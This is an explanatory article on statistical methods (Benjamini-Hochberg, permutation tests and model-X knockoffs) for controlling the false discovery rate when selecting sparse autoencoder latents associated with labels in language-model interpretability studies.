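# Controlling the false discovery rate when selecting sparse autoencoder features

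## Sparse autoencoder latents and the problem of testing thousands at once

A language model represents each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recomputes at every layer. The individual numbers are hard for people to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the list as a combination of learned directions, using only a few of its many directions for any one token. Each direction has its own unit, called a latent, and researchers hope that a latent tracks something people can name, such as a language, a grammatical form or an expression of praise. A researcher studying how a model handles sentiment can then search the SAE for latents associated with positive or negative texts.

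Searching thousands of latents is unreliable because, in any finite collection of texts, some will match the label by chance. Genomics faces the same problem with thousands of genes, and much of its solution builds on the work of Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, who proposed in 1995 to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected items. Interpretability research has been slow to adopt this approach. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review by Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), still lists multiple-testing frameworks for screening thousands of neurons among the contributions statisticians could make.

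### How an SAE encodes and decodes

Write x for the activation vector at one token, with n entries. The encoder computes m latent activations from it:

z = ReLU(Wx + c)

Here W is a learned matrix, c is a learned vector, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The vector dⱼ is the direction that belongs to latent j, and b is a fixed offset. A latent "fires" on a token when its activation zⱼ is above zero, and it then adds zⱼdⱼ to the rebuilt vector. Training looks for the weights that make the following quantity small on average over a great many tokens, in the form given by Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*:

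‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, so that most latents stay at zero on most tokens, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Some later designs drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations.

The number of latents m is usually far larger than n because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. This would explain why individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, a dictionary with only n entries would be too small to include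 all the features.

Because the larger dictionary has more directions than dimensions, many different combinations of directions can rebuild the same vector, and training favors one over another only for being sparser. The training objective doesn't refer to sentiment or any other concept, and nothing prevents two latents from sharing one. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) points out that an SAE can spread a single concept across several latents whose activations depend on one another. That dependence complicates nearly every statistical method for choosing latents.

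### From tokens to a table

Labels usually belong to whole texts, while latents have a value on every token, so a study has to reduce each latent to one number per text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this for 113 datasets in which each prompt has a target of 0 or 1. They ran the language model Gemma-2-9B on every prompt, took the activation vector at the last token, where the model has processed the whole prompt, and passed that vector through the SAE's encoder. The result is a table with one row per prompt and one column per latent, plus a column of targets. With the SAEs they relied on most, the table has about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latent columns.

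An alternative to using each latent's value at the last token is to take its maximum over all the tokens of the text. A latent that fires on "superb" early in a review may be back at zero by the last token, so last-token pooling would miss a strong response that max-pooling captures. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on latents with classifiers built on the raw last-token activations. The latent-based classifiers did better on 2.2% of datasets with last-token values and on 19.6% with maxima, though the second figure fell to 8.7% once the competing classifiers could also use the whole text. Any claim about a latent is therefore specific to the pooling method used.

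Once the table exists, the statistical analysis uses only a column of labels Y and many columns Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₘ, each of which may or may not be related to Y. The SAE itself has no further role in the analysis.

### The arithmetic of chance

To test a single latent, researchers usually state a null hypothesis that there is no relation of some specified kind, then compute a p-value. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, define the p-value as the smallest significance level at which the test would reject the null. If the null is true, the chance of a p-value of u or less is at most u, whatever u is. Testing at a threshold of 0.05 therefore rejects, on average, at most one in twenty true nulls.

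One in twenty is tolerable for one test. The SAE in Enkhbayar's study, which asks which latents are real for a sentiment task, has 32,768 latents. Suppose that none of them has any relation to the label. Testing each at p < 0.05 should still let through about

32,768 × 0.05 ≈ 1,638

latents. If the tests were independent, the count would land between roughly 1,560 and 1,720 in nineteen analyses out of twenty. Correlation between latents leaves the expected count where it is but can make the actual count swing much more widely. (Real counts may also run lower. An exact test cannot give a p-value under 0.05 to a latent that fires on two texts in a balanced collection of thousands, and one that never fires cannot pass at all.)

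Most of the selected latents can be false positives even when some latents are related to the label. If 100 are related and the test detects all of them, about 1,633 of the other 32,668 will still pass by chance, so about 94% of the selected latents will be false positives. A researcher who reads through the list and reports twenty latents with appealing top examples cannot tell how many of those twenty are among the 100.

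### Counting the errors

The strictest response is to control the familywise error rate (FWER), the probability of selecting at least one latent whose null is true. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here, each p-value must be below 0.05 / 32,768, or about 0.0000015. Lehmann and Romano note that with tens or hundreds of thousands of tests, controlling the FWER at conventional levels is so strict that it leaves little chance of detecting real departures from the null. A researcher screening latents for further study may also accept some false positives, provided they are few relative to the true positives.

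The false discovery proportion (FDP) measures exactly that:

FDP = (selected latents whose null is true) / (all selected latents)

The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the fraction of selected latents whose null hypotheses are true. If five of fifty selected latents have true nulls, the FDP is 10%. By convention, it is zero when the analysis selects nothing. An analyst can't compute the FDP on real data without knowing which nulls are true. A procedure can instead control the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected FDP over repetitions of the whole analysis on fresh data.

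An FDR of 10% is an average, though people often misread it as a limit on the share of false discoveries in a particular list. A procedure that returned a list with no false discoveries nine times in ten and a list of only false discoveries the tenth time would have an FDR of exactly 10%. Enkhbayar treats the average as a limit in suggesting that researchers can report that at most 10% of their discoveries are false. Lehmann and Romano show that if a method controls the FDR at level q, the probability that the FDP exceeds γ is at most q/γ. For q = 10% and γ = 50%, the chance that more than half the list is false can therefore be as high as 20% under this bound. The bound is crude and many procedures will do better, but the FDR guarantee alone is not enough to establish a stronger one.

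*Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues, 2025) shows that when variables are correlated, the results from a single dataset can be much further from the average. Kanduri and colleagues generated thousands of datasets in which every null was true and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the standard method of FDR control, at 5%. When every null is true, any selection has an FDP of 100%, so the FDR equals the chance of selecting anything. The procedure controlled the FDR as intended, and more than 95% of the datasets gave no findings. In the rest, the number of false findings sometimes reached about 20% of all the variables. It sometimes reached 85% on real metabolite measurements with shuffled group labels, which had only about 65 variables but strong correlations. An analyst who saw such a long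 list of findings might conclude that they could not all be noise. These percentages come from simulated and biological data and do not carry over to SAEs, but latents that share a concept are also correlated, so the same mechanism applies.

### Three null hypotheses

Each of these error rates depends on the number of true null hypotheses that an analysis rejects, so it has no meaning until the analyst specifies the null. Work on latents involves at least three different nulls.

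- The **marginal null** for latent j holds that Zⱼ is independent of the label Y.
- The **conditional null** holds that Zⱼ is independent of Y once the values of all the other tested latents are known. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, build their method on this definition.
- The **interventional null** holds that a specified change to the latent has no effect on the model's output.

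Unlike the marginal and conditional nulls, which are about the table of texts and latents, the interventional null is about the model, so testing it means changing something inside the model and running it again.

The most common such change is ablation, which removes a latent's contribution from the activations by setting the latent either to zero (which subtracts zⱼdⱼ from x) or to a reference value such as its average. The rest of the model then runs on the edited activations, and the experimenter compares its output with the output of the unedited run.

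The interventional null has to specify the intervention because the same latent can satisfy the null for ablation and violate it for steering. Ablating a latent to zero has no effect on a text where it never fires, while steering, which adds a multiple of dⱼ to the activations, may have a large effect on the same text.

A hypothetical example shows how the three differ. Two latents, A and B, fire on words of praise, and B duplicates A. The label records whether a human reader judged a review positive, and that judgment depends on the praise that A detects. The model's later layers respond to B's direction in the activations but not to A's.

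The marginal null is false for both latents, since both are associated with positive reviews. The interventional null is true for A, because ablating it doesn't change the output, and false for B. If B is an exact copy of A, the conditional null is true for both, because neither adds information once the other is known. Candès and colleagues note that their definition makes every variable in an exact functional relation count as null, and that this oddity disappears with the slightest noise. If B equals A plus a small random error unrelated to the label, the conditional null is false for A, which carries information about the label that B lacks, and true for B, which adds nothing once A is known.

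| Null hypothesis | Latent A (the original) | Latent B (the copy) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | false | false |
| Conditional, exact copy | true | true |
| Conditional, copy with slight noise | false | true |
| Interventional, for ablation | true | false |

If an analysis selects both A and B, the FDP is zero under the marginal null. Under the conditional null, it is 100% for the exact copy and 50% for the noisy copy, where B is the false discovery. Under the interventional null, it is 50%, and A is the false discovery. For the noisy copy, a conditional test with unlimited data would therefore keep A, which the model does not use, and discard B, which it does.

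Guo and colleagues give a similar numerical example, in which the activation vector contains the same quantity twice and the output equals the second copy. Raising only the first copy doesn't change the output, even though a regression of the output on the first copy has a slope of 1.

Whether a latent's conditional null is true also depends on which other latents are in the table. If an earlier filter had removed A, the table would no longer contain a similar but more informative latent than B, and B's conditional null would be false. A conditional test is also not just a stricter marginal test, because a latent's conditional null can be false when its marginal null is true. Candès and colleagues give the example of two fair coin flips and a label that is 1 when exactly one of them comes up heads. Each coin's marginal null is true because that coin alone is unrelated to the label, but its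 conditional null is false because the two coins together determine the label.

People who ask whether a latent is real want to know more than whether its association with a label is due to chance. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human writing from ChatGPT's with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The machine-written texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones, which more often ended in a space. This association is not due to chance, so a correction for multiple testing should keep the latent, but it would satisfy hardly anyone looking for a latent that represents machine authorship. A researcher who calls a latent real could mean that its activation goes with the label, that it adds information the other tested latents lack, or that the model's output depends on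 it.

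## How Benjamini-Hochberg selects latents from p-values

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) takes one p-value per latent and returns a list of selected latents. It uses no other information about the latents, so errors in the p-values can change which latents it selects.

### From activations to a p-value

Suppose we have 1,000 texts, half of them with a positive label, and a latent that fires on 50 of the 1,000. After pooling over tokens, the latent's column in the table has 950 zeros and 50 positive numbers.

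A two-sample t-test compares the latent's mean activation in the two groups:

t = (mean₁ − mean₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here s² is the variance within a group and n is the number of texts in it. Reading a p-value from the t distribution assumes that both means are close to normally distributed. Five hundred texts per group would usually be enough for that, but only 50 texts in this column have nonzero activations. If a latent fires on six texts, a single strong activation can determine both the difference in means and its standard error. The approximation also has to hold far into the tail, because selecting a single latent out of 32,768 at an FDR of 10% requires a p-value of at most about 0.000003. A t-test also only detects differences in means. A latent that fires weakly on many positive texts and strongly on a few negative ones can have the same mean in both groups, even though its marginal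 null is false.

The Mann-Whitney-Wilcoxon rank test sorts the texts by activation and adds up the ranks of the positive ones, so an activation's size matters only through its rank. The textbook version assumes no ties, but here 950 texts tie at zero, which cuts the variance of the rank sum to about 14% of the textbook value. Ignoring the ties makes the standard deviation about 2.6 times too large, so the test misses latents it could have detected. After correcting for ties, the test mostly compares how often the latent fires in each group, because the order among the 50 firing texts contributes little.

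*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses SAE latents to find themes in survey answers. Carlson records only whether a latent fires on any token of a text, arguing that nobody understands well what the size of an activation means.

A permutation test avoids approximations. The analyst leaves the activations alone, shuffles the labels across the texts B times, and recomputes the chosen statistic after each shuffle. If b of the shuffles give a statistic at least as extreme as the real one, then

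p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

The added ones count the real labelling as one more shuffle, which it is if the null is true. The test assumes only exchangeability, meaning that under the null every ordering of the labels across the texts was equally likely. Zeros and ties don't make the test invalid because they are the same in every shuffle.

The permutation test has limited power for latents that fire on few texts. If a latent fires on k texts, all of them positive, roughly one shuffle in 2ᵏ will also make them all positive, and as many will make them all negative. A two-sided p-value therefore can't fall much below 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, and reaching 0.000003 takes 20 firing texts. Carlson recommends dropping latents that never fire, since they can't pass anyway. This reduces the number of tests, and the p-values remain valid because the decision doesn't use the labels.

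### The rule and an example

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ ≤ p₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₘ₎. For a target level q, BH finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k·q/m

and selects the k latents with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, it selects nothing. With ten latents and q = 0.1, the threshold rises in steps of 0.01.

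| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.05 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.06 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.08 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.10 | no | no |

The last p-value to meet its threshold is the fourth, so BH selects the first four latents. This includes the third, even though its p-value is above its threshold. If the fourth p-value had been 0.041, BH would have selected only two latents.

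The BH rule can be read as estimating the share of false positives among the selected latents, as Benjamini and Hochberg also point out. If m latents are tested with a cut-off of t, at most m × t true nulls should pass on average. Dividing m × t by the number of latents that pass gives a rough upper estimate of the false share. With m = 10, three latents pass at a cut-off of 0.034, and the estimate is 0.34/3, or about 11%. At 0.038, four pass and the estimate falls to 0.38/4, or 9.5%. At 0.07, five pass and it rises to 0.7/5, or 14%. BH selects the longest list of latents whose estimate is no higher than q.

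Bonferroni at the same level compares every p-value with 0.1/10 = 0.01 and selects two latents. Holm's method, a 1979 refinement that also controls the FWER, compares the smallest p-value with q/m, the next with q/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it stops at the third, since 0.034 is above 0.1/8 = 0.0125, and also selects two. With 32,768 latents, Holm's method improves little on Bonferroni, because its threshold rises by only 0.3% after 100 selections. BH's threshold is by then a hundred times its starting value.

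Benjamini and Hochberg's example was a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons. At a level of 0.05, Bonferroni rejected three nulls and BH rejected four. The fourth was for the mortality comparison, and part of the trial's conclusion was based on that comparison. In one of Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, with 32 tests and no true nulls, Bonferroni detected 42% of the effects and BH detected 65%.

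### Why the average stays below the target

Benjamini and Hochberg proved by induction that BH controls the FDR when the tests are independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) gave a shorter proof in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*.

Take a latent j whose null is true. If BH selects it as one of K latents, it adds 1/K to the FDP. Now set its p-value to zero, run BH again, and call the number of selected latents Kⱼ. This number depends only on the other p-values. In the real analysis, BH selects latent j exactly when pⱼ ≤ Kⱼ·q/m, and the total number selected is then Kⱼ. If pⱼ is independent of the other p-values, this happens with probability at most Kⱼ·q/m, so on average latent j adds at most

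(1/Kⱼ) × (Kⱼ·q/m) = q/m

A longer list of selected latents raises the p-value threshold but reduces each false selection's share of the list by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. If m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, the false discovery rate is at most q·m₀/m, which is no more than q.

The argument holds as long as a true null gives a p-value of u or less with probability at most u. The original proof assumed that null p-values are uniform between 0 and 1. This is false for a latent that fires on a dozen texts, because its p-value can take only a few distinct values. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version of the proof covers such discrete p-values.

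### When the latents are correlated

If latents are correlated, pⱼ may be small in just those samples where Kⱼ is small too, and the cancellation fails. Benjamini and Yekutieli show that BH still controls the FDR under positive regression dependence. Let X be the vector of test statistics, with larger values meaning stronger evidence. Call a set D of such vectors increasing if raising any entry of a vector in D leaves the vector in D. The condition is that, for every true null j and every increasing set D,

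P(X is in D, given Xⱼ = x) never falls as x rises.

The condition requires that learning one null latent has a larger statistic never makes it less likely that the statistics as a whole are large. One-sided tests with normally distributed statistics meet it if no true null's statistic is negatively correlated with any other statistic.

A similar count gives Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction for arbitrary dependence. The p-value of a true null falls between the (k − 1)th and kth thresholds with probability about q/m. BH can then select that latent only if it selects at least k in all, so the latent adds at most 1/k to the FDP. Summing over k bounds each true null's contribution to the FDR by (q/m) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). Running BH at q / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) therefore restores control at q.

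At 32,768 tests the sum is about 11, so an analyst who wants an FDR of 10% has to run BH at 0.9%. In the ten-latent example the sum is 2.93 and the corrected procedure selects one latent, fewer than Bonferroni. That is no reason to prefer the correction for safety, because Bonferroni holds under any dependence as well, and a method that controls the FWER also controls the FDR. With 32,768 latents, the corrected threshold is looser than Bonferroni's only from the eleventh latent on. (A variant called e-BH, which takes e-values instead of p-values, needs no such factor.)

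An analyst probably can't assume that latents meet the positive-dependence condition. A latent for French text and a latent for German text rarely fire together, so they are negatively correlated, and their test statistics tend to be too. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, cite conditions under which statistics that relate many gene measurements to one outcome have exactly the same correlations as the measurements. They also note that correlated two-sided tests violate the positive-dependence condition, and a researcher who doesn't know in advance which label a latent favors will use two-sided tests. Carlson, working with about 10,000 latents, likewise rules out methods that assume positive regression dependence, and instead controls the probability of k or more false selections.

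BH may still control the FDR when the proof doesn't apply. However, *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) shows that it can fail for two-sided tests on correlated normal statistics. For about twenty years, statisticians had widely believed, based on simulations, that BH controls the FDR for such tests whatever the correlations. The language model GPT-5.6 Pro produced the counterexample, and Dobriban checked it. In it, 96% of the statistics are null, and one shared factor pushes them in one direction and the real effects in the other. For some values of the factor, the real effects lengthen the list of selections, which loosens the threshold when the null statistics are also more likely to be extreme. At a target of 1%, the FDR exceeds 1.04%.

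That excess is small for a model built to break the procedure, but we don't yet know how much larger it could be under other correlations. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, show that the FDR can't keep growing with the number of tests if the correlation between two normal statistics shrinks fast enough with their distance in the list. Genes along a chromosome may behave like that. An SAE numbers its latents arbitrarily, so the result applies only if they can be reordered so that distant latents are nearly uncorrelated. On this evidence, plain BH is a reasonable choice for keeping the average false discovery proportion near its target, and dividing q by 11 is a severe correction for dependence that nobody has shown latents to have.

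### Why false discoveries arrive in clusters

The average can be low even when a few datasets have a great many false discoveries and most have none, which is the pattern Kanduri and colleagues found. A single shared factor can cause this. Suppose text length is unrelated to the label in general, but the positive reviews in one sample happen to be longer. With max-pooling, a longer text gives every latent more tokens on which to fire, so thousands of latents have higher pooled activations in the positive group at once. Once many p-values are small, BH's threshold rises and it selects still more latents. In most samples, the two groups have similar text lengths and there are few false discoveries.

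Kluger and Owen call this behavior bursty and ask which correlations produce it. They simulated 22,283 test statistics, 10% of them with real effects, and applied BH at 10% in 25,000 runs for each of four correlation structures. The FDR stayed below 10% in all four. When the correlations came from a three-factor model fitted to gene-expression data from a muscular dystrophy study, the FDP had a long tail of very high values. Dividing those correlations by ten made the tail milder. When the statistics were correlated only within blocks of about 100, the FDP was usually close to the target, even with correlations of 0.5 inside the blocks.

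For latents, this makes a factor common to the whole SAE, such as text length, more dangerous than a concept that the SAE has spread over a hundred latents. The spread-out concept is only safe if there are many true discoveries, as in Kluger and Owen's simulation, which had over 2,000 real effects. If only 30 latents are related to the label, one block of 100 near-copies that passes by chance will make up most of the list. In their theory, the worst bursts of false discoveries also occur when there are both shared factors and sparse effects, and effects are likely to be sparse in a search for the few latents behind a specific behavior.

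One suggested approach is to estimate the shared factors and remove them before running BH. An analyst who suspects that text length is one of these factors could compare only texts of similar length, but this tests a slightly different null hypothesis, that the latent is independent of the label among such texts.

### How many shuffles a permutation test needs

With B shuffles, no permutation p-value can be smaller than 1/(B + 1). BH selects k latents only if the kth p-value is at most k·q/m, so it selects nothing unless

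k ≥ m / (q × (B + 1))

This is the length of the shortest list BH can return. For 32,768 latents and q = 0.1, it depends on B as follows.

| Shuffles | Smallest possible p-value | Shortest possible list |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 3,277 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 328 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 33 |
| 99,999 | 0.00001 | 4 |
| 327,679 | 0.000003 | 1 |

If 200 of an SAE's latents have overwhelming associations with the label and the rest have none, 999 shuffles will probably give an empty list. About 33 true nulls should also reach the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, by chance. That makes about 233 latents at 0.001, but BH needs 328 there to select them. An empty list from a test with few shuffles is therefore weak evidence that no latent is related to the label. The same limit applies to Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee's *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026),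 which uses 100 shuffles and 10,240 latents. Under the add-one rule, the shortest possible nonempty list at 5% would have 2,028 latents.

A long list has a related problem, since some null latents tie with the strongest latents by chance and ranking by p-value can't separate them. More shuffles would address both problems. For a difference in means, they take fairly little compute, because each shuffle of the labels can be used for every latent and the model doesn't have to run again. Another option is to choose a few hundred candidate latents on one half of the texts and test only those on the other half, which lowers m.

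### Tokens and templates are not independent samples

A study of 200 reviews with 150 tokens each has 30,000 activations per latent, and it is tempting to test all 30,000. But tokens in one review share a topic, an author and a label, and their activations tend to resemble one another. If the correlation between two tokens of the same review is ρ, the variance of the difference between the groups is larger than the token-level formula gives by a factor of

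1 + (150 − 1) × ρ

For ρ = 0.1, the variance inflation factor is 15.9, so the true standard error is about four times the reported one. A null latent will then have a z-score beyond ±4 about one time in three, instead of the one time in 16,000 expected if the reported standard error were correct. If all 32,768 latents were null and had standard errors understated by this much, more than 10,000 would have p-values below 0.0001, and BH would select them.

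Dependence between the rows of the table makes each individual p-value invalid. Neither BH nor the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction can fix this, because both require valid p-values. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction allows for dependence between latents, which are the columns of the table.

Shuffling labels across whole texts fixes this problem. All the tokens in a review keep their activations and receive the same shuffled label, so every shuffle preserves the similarity among tokens in the same review, and the spread of the shuffled statistics reflects it. Reducing each latent's activations to one number per text before testing also fixes the problem if the texts are independent. Carlson's analysis uses this second approach, with one row per text and independently sampled texts.

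Prompts often aren't independent, because researchers generate them from templates. A hundred prompts that differ only in the name of a city share nearly all their wording, and a latent that responds to the wording will fire on all of them or none. If each template belongs to one label, the analyst has to shuffle labels between whole templates. Suppose there are 2,000 prompts from ten positive and ten negative templates. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten are positive, so a two-sided p-value can't go below 2/184,756, or about 0.00001, and BH's shortest list for 32,768 latents at 10% has four entries. With five templates per label there are only 252 ways, the smallest p-value is about 0.008, and the shortest list has 2,601. Neither extra shuffles nor extra prompts from the same templates can lower these floors. Only more templates can. (If every template yields prompts with both labels,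 shuffling labels within each template is the better choice, since the shared wording then can't explain a difference between the groups.)

### Duplicates count as true discoveries

The t-test, the rank test and the label permutation all test the marginal null, so by default BH controls the FDR with respect to that null. Every near-copy of a predictive latent then counts as a true discovery.

Similar latents also affect the rest of the list. Suppose an SAE splits praise across 90 similar latents, and BH selects all 90 along with ten latents that have no relation to the label. The FDP is 10%, as intended. If an analyst merges the 90 copies into a single finding, the list has eleven findings, ten of them false. The ten errors were within the target only because the 90 copies were counted separately, so BH's guarantee doesn't apply to the merged list.

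BH would work equally well with p-values for the conditional null, under which a latent that copies another and adds no information about the label counts as a false discovery. These p-values usually come from regressing the label on all the latents at once. But with 32,768 latents and a few thousand texts, ordinary regression has no unique solution, so it can't produce them.

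## How knockoffs select latents without p-values

Testing the conditional null would exclude latents that predict the label only because they correlate with other latents, but BH needs valid p-values for that test. Ordinary regression can give badly wrong p-values even when there are more texts than latents. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 samples, 200 variables and labels drawn by fair coin flips, so every null was true. The standard p-value for a variable fell below 0.001 in 1.5% of the simulations, about 15 times as often as a valid p-value would. When the variables were independent, the excess was just as large with 5,000 samples and 2,000 variables.

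To select latents without p-values, the analyst generates a synthetic copy of each one, called a knockoff, that relates to the other latents as the original does. The analyst then fits a regression on the originals and knockoffs together. The number of knockoffs that appear more important than their originals estimates how many originals look important only by chance. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced the method for linear regression with at least as many samples as variables. Candès and colleagues extended it to model-X knockoffs, which allow any number of variables and any relation between the variables and the outcome, but require the analyst to know the joint distribution of the variables.

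### What makes a copy a knockoff

Let Z₁, …, Zₘ be the latents' activations on one text and Z̃₁, …, Z̃ₘ their knockoffs. Model-X knockoffs have two properties.

- **Swap exchangeability:** exchanging any set of latents with their own knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 2m values unchanged.
- **Independence from the label given the originals:** once the values of all the original latents are known, the knockoffs carry no further information about Y.

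With three latents, for example, (Z₁, Z₂, Z₃, Z̃₁, Z̃₂, Z̃₃) must have the same distribution as (Z₁, Z̃₂, Z̃₃, Z̃₁, Z₂, Z₃), which swaps the second and third latents with their knockoffs. A knockoff therefore fires as often and as strongly as its original and has the same correlation with every other latent.

The definition leaves open only how closely a latent resembles its own knockoff. An exact copy would satisfy both properties but be useless, because no regression could distinguish it from the original. The analyst therefore wants each knockoff to differ from its original as much as swap exchangeability allows.

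Knockoffs are independent of the label given the original latents if the program that generates them never uses the label. Swap exchangeability is much harder to achieve, and the usual way to get it is to treat the latents as multivariate normal.

### Knockoffs can be associated with the label

A knockoff has no association with the response beyond what the original features explain, but its overall association with the response can still be strong. Enkhbayar defines knockoffs correctly but then makes the common mistake of describing them as guaranteed to have no association with the response. Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, are closer in calling them conditionally independent of the response.

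Suppose latent A has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, latent B has a correlation of 0.6 with A, and B is related to the label only through A. B's conditional null is then true. If the relations are linear, B's correlation with the label is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. B's knockoff must also have a correlation of 0.6 with A, so its correlation with the label is 0.3 as well.

B's knockoff is a fair control only if it has this association. B's resemblance to A gives it an advantage in the regression, so B would beat a control without that advantage too often. Barber and Candès showed how much this matters by replacing knockoffs with shuffled copies of the variables. They randomly reassigned whole rows of variables to samples, which preserves the correlations among the copies but removes their correlations with the originals and the outcome. Their data had 300 samples and 100 variables, 30 of which affected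 the outcome, and every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.3. At a target FDR of 20%, the actual FDR was 12.29% with knockoffs and 45.61% with shuffled copies.

Shuffling the labels is still a valid way to test the marginal null, but not the conditional null. Under the conditional null, a latent may be associated with the label through other latents, and shuffling destroys that association.

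### From knockoffs to a list of latents

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Generate a knockoff of every latent for every text.
2. Fit one L1-penalized regression of the label on all 2m columns, originals and knockoffs together.
3. For each latent, subtract the absolute coefficient of the knockoff from that of the original: Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|.
4. Choose a threshold τ and select every latent with Wⱼ ≥ τ.

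For a label with two values, the regression is logistic. The L1 penalty is a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, the same kind of penalty that many SAEs apply to their activations. It sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so the regression can run with more columns than texts. Once A is in the model, neither B nor B's knockoff improves the fit much, so both tend to get coefficients at or near zero.

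A large positive W is evidence against the conditional null. Because W uses absolute coefficients, its sign doesn't show whether a latent is associated with positive or negative reviews.

The analyst can compute W in other ways, provided that swapping a latent with its knockoff reverses the sign of that latent's W and leaves the others unchanged. The originals and knockoffs must therefore get the same scaling and penalty. The analyst can choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation if it uses all 2m columns. Candès and colleagues also suggest random forests and Bayesian models, and Liao and colleagues use neural networks. A poor model or a false Bayesian prior reduces power but doesn't invalidate the error control.

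For a target FDR of q, the knockoff+ rule takes the smallest threshold t > 0 for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

If no threshold qualifies, knockoff+ selects nothing. As in BH, the left-hand side estimates the share of selected latents that are false positives, but knockoff+ estimates the number of false positives by counting latents on the negative side.

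In this example, twelve latents have W values of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, −4, 3.5, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and −1, and q = 0.2.

| Threshold t | Latents with W ≥ t | Latents with W ≤ −t | Estimated false share | At most 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1/1 = 1.00 | no |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 | no |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 1/3 = 0.33 | no |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 | no |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 | yes |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 | no |
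| 3.5 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 | no |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 | no |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 2/8 = 0.25 | no |
| 1.5 | 9 | 1 | 2/9 = 0.22 | no |
| 1.2 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 | yes |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 3/10 = 0.30 | no |

Thresholds of 5 and 1.2 both qualify. The rule takes the smaller one, so τ = 1.2 and knockoff+ selects all ten latents with positive W.

### Why the signs of null latents are coin flips

If a latent's conditional null is true, swapping its column with its knockoff's column gives data that are as likely to occur as the real data. By swap exchangeability, the 2m columns have the same joint distribution after the swap. Their relation to the label also stays the same, because the label doesn't depend on the knockoff once the original latents are known, and under the conditional null it doesn't depend on this latent once the other latents are known.

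The swap turns W into −W, so a null latent's W is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size. The same argument works for any set of null latents swapped together, so their signs are independent however strongly the latents are correlated. BH lacks this protection because correlated latents give correlated p-values.

At the chosen threshold τ, let R be the number of selected latents, V⁺ the number of null latents with W ≥ τ, and V⁻ the number of null latents with W ≤ −τ. Then

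FDP = V⁺/R = (1 + V⁻)/R × V⁺/(1 + V⁻)

The rule ensures that (1 + V⁻)/R is at most q, because V⁻ can't exceed the total number of latents with W ≤ −τ. The FDR is therefore at most q if V⁺/(1 + V⁻) is at most 1 on average.

For a threshold fixed in advance, this follows from the coin flips. Suppose two null latents have |W| above the threshold. The ratio is 2 if both have positive W, with probability 1/4, 1/2 if their signs differ, with probability 1/2, and 0 if both have negative W. The average is 0.75. With n null latents, the average is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is always below 1. Without the 1 added to the denominator, the ratio would divide by zero whenever all the null latents had positive W.

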